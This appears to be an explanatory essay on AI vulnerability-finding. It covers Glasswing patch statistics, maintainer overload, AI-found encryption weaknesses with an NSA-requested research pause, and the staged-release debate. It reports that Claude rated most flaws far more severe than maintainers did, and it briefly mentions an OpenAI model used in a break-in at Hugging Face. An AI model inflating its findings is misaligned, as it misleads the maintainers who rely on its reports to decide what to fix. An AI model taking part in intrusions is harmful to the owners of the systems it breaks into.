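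Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws and a dashboard with overall counts. The ledger shows hashes in place of the details until Anthropic can publish them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which counts recorded and exploited flaws, has followed both the ledger and the dashboard. The table combines counts from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) with later ones from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) and from Anthropic.

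| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| In the ledger as reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| In the ledger as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| In the ledger as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| In the ledger as withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure". The German site KIberblick checked that count against Anthropic's dashboard and reported in *Glasswing* (2026) that maintainers had published fixes for 629 of the flaws, including some where they never answered Anthropic's report. The ledger marks only 217 of these as fixed. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells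 vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest of its own in the subject.

Even the better figure is poor, since 629 is 12 per cent of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent maintainers by November. Over the previous two months, the number of reported flaws not marked fixed grew by 2,770, while the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already had.

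Maintainers won't need to patch every reported flaw, because many of the reports are wrong. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94 per cent, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them unchecked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer program included in many other programs, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed or began to assess, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck. Maintainers have to read false reports before rejecting them, which leaves less time for the real ones.

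Exaggerated severity ratings make this worse. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A maintainer who has time to fix only five flaws this week can't use the ratings to choose them if nearly all are rated high or critical.

Defenders no longer get a head start on some flaws in curl. According to KIberblick, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because it was getting so many. Attackers can now read about those flaws as soon as the people who have to fix them.

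Delay also gives others time to find the same flaws. Maintainers had patched at least 18 before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had presumably found those. The rise in duplicates from two to 1,654 may also reflect independent discovery, although some could be flaws Anthropic found twice. If a maintainer or rival researcher can find the same flaw within months, a criminal probably can too.

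So far there is little sign that criminals have exploited the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of 442 that had been catalogued, and attackers had exploited two of them. At the usual exploitation rate of about 1.4 per cent, one would expect six. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that the flaws were never very dangerous. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time, which was the project's purpose. Newly published flaws have also had less time to attract attacks.

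KIberblick runs its own small flaw-finding project, which checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before a maintainer sees it. The site says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports, compared with 12 per cent of Anthropic's, though that comes to only 96 fixes against Anthropic's 629. It reasonably concludes that checking is the bottleneck, and Anthropic agrees.

Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own programs. Anthropic says fixes are slower elsewhere because they depend on volunteers and because flaws have to be reported to somebody else. This suggests that maintainers would benefit from help with sorting reports and writing patches. Anthropic has begun to support a foundation that helps them sort reports, and it says many partners now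 have Mythos write patches as well. A volunteer would still have to check that a patch doesn't break anything, but would receive a proposed fix along with the description of the problem.

### When the repair takes years

In December 2026 a dispute began over a much slower kind of repair. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They don't affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different problems and are meant to resist quantum computers.

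Defenders can therefore fix the problem by switching to the newer methods. Every bank, browser, payment terminal and government network that uses the old ones has to switch, and many had planned to take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. If organisations in general took two years on average and the head start lasted three months, the formula above implies that 12 per cent of them would switch in time. Switching also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already stored in the hope of reading them later.

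Both companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and added safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's own, wanted them to do more. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government privately, starting in the summer, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China would steal the work.

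VandeHei was not sure that all of the companies had paused. Geo News reported that, according to Reuters' sources, all three had, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The joint statement did not announce a pause and cited an argument against slowing research. The sources also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the industry doing sensitive cryptography work, and a right to see important findings first.

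The argument that the companies cited came from *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, and welcomes closer work with security agencies, but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. She argues that people trust a method of encryption because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so a ban on trying would leave everyone relying on methods that nobody had tested properly. She adds that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

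The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case in which government officials were right to decide who sees what and when.

A pause could lengthen the head start if theft were the main danger, but it doesn't slow a rival working on the same problem. In the example with three ways for a head start to end, removing all risk of a leak would lengthen the average head start only from 4 months to 4.8. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, a large part of a 90-day lead.

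That loss is easy to overstate, though, because the pause doesn't delay the main repair. Organisations can switch to post-quantum methods without further research. The pause does delay the search for weaknesses in those methods, and it would be bad to discover one after finishing an expensive switch. Goldwasser's distinction seems right here. The NSA has a good case for controlling who hears about a working attack, but a weaker one for stopping companies from finding out whether an attack exists.

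### Who should have the strongest models?

People on both sides of the debate over staged release mostly accept that powerful abilities will spread, but they disagree about what to do before then. Anthropic and Willison want defenders to have the strongest models early. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, puts less emphasis on the model itself. In the essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner describes "adaptation buffers", the periods between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and the time when it becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to have. Toner argues that society should use each buffer to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA before a model that could help make a pathogen is widely available. A buffer exists even without a staged release, because at first only a few companies can afford to build the model.

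Others want wide release, so that everyone can defend themselves. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Meta's open-weight models in 2024, saying that large institutions with more computing power could use them to keep smaller bad actors in check. Still others think developers shouldn't release their strongest models to the public at all. According to VandeHei, the American government has already done something similar, rejecting or pulling back several models without saying why.

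Small maintainers may gain the most from wide release, because they are the last to get into a scheme for selected partners, but it can also add to their workload. curl's maintainers already had plenty of findings and too little time to deal with them. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have brought them more reports from more people, along with more attackers. Toner's approach suits small maintainers better if somebody uses the buffer to pay for their work. Keeping the strongest models private would spare them the extra load only until an open-weight model caught up, and then they would face it with no warning.

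A group of 200 organisations can do more repairs than a group of 50, but it is harder to keep secure because each added partner is one more place where a leak can start. By November Anthropic had found about 33,000 possible flaws that it hadn't yet reported to anyone. If only half were real, a thief who got the list would have more than 16,000 flaws to exploit in other people's software, even without the model. Faster reporting would shrink the list, but the maintainers can't take reports any faster.

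A private model can also do harm without leaking. The main OpenAI model in the break-in at Hugging Face was never intended for release, and Hugging Face had no chance to prepare for it.

Early access also concentrates power. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the largest companies in the world, which could make their products safer than those of competitors that Anthropic hadn't chosen. Anthropic had good reason to pick them, since billions of people depend on their software, but customers and smaller firms had no say in the choice. Secret decisions by the NSA are even harder to challenge. VandeHei thinks the agency's work with the companies has been smart and proactive, and it may have been, but outsiders can't tell whether the agency blocked a model because of a real danger or for some other reason. Toner objects to strict controls on similar grounds, because enforcing them would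 require a lot of surveillance and central power. Wide release avoids this problem, but it gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

The last drawback is the easiest to overlook, because nobody can list the discoveries that people would have made with a model they couldn't use. AI Dungeon, the game whose players got GPT-3 to reason step by step, began as a student's hackathon project built on GPT-2. A committee choosing trustworthy defenders would have been unlikely to pick that student early. Staged release only delays such discoveries, whereas permanent secrecy prevents them, but either way the developer learns less about its own model. The developer could give early access to some people with no obvious reason to have it, though each of them would add to the risk of a leak.
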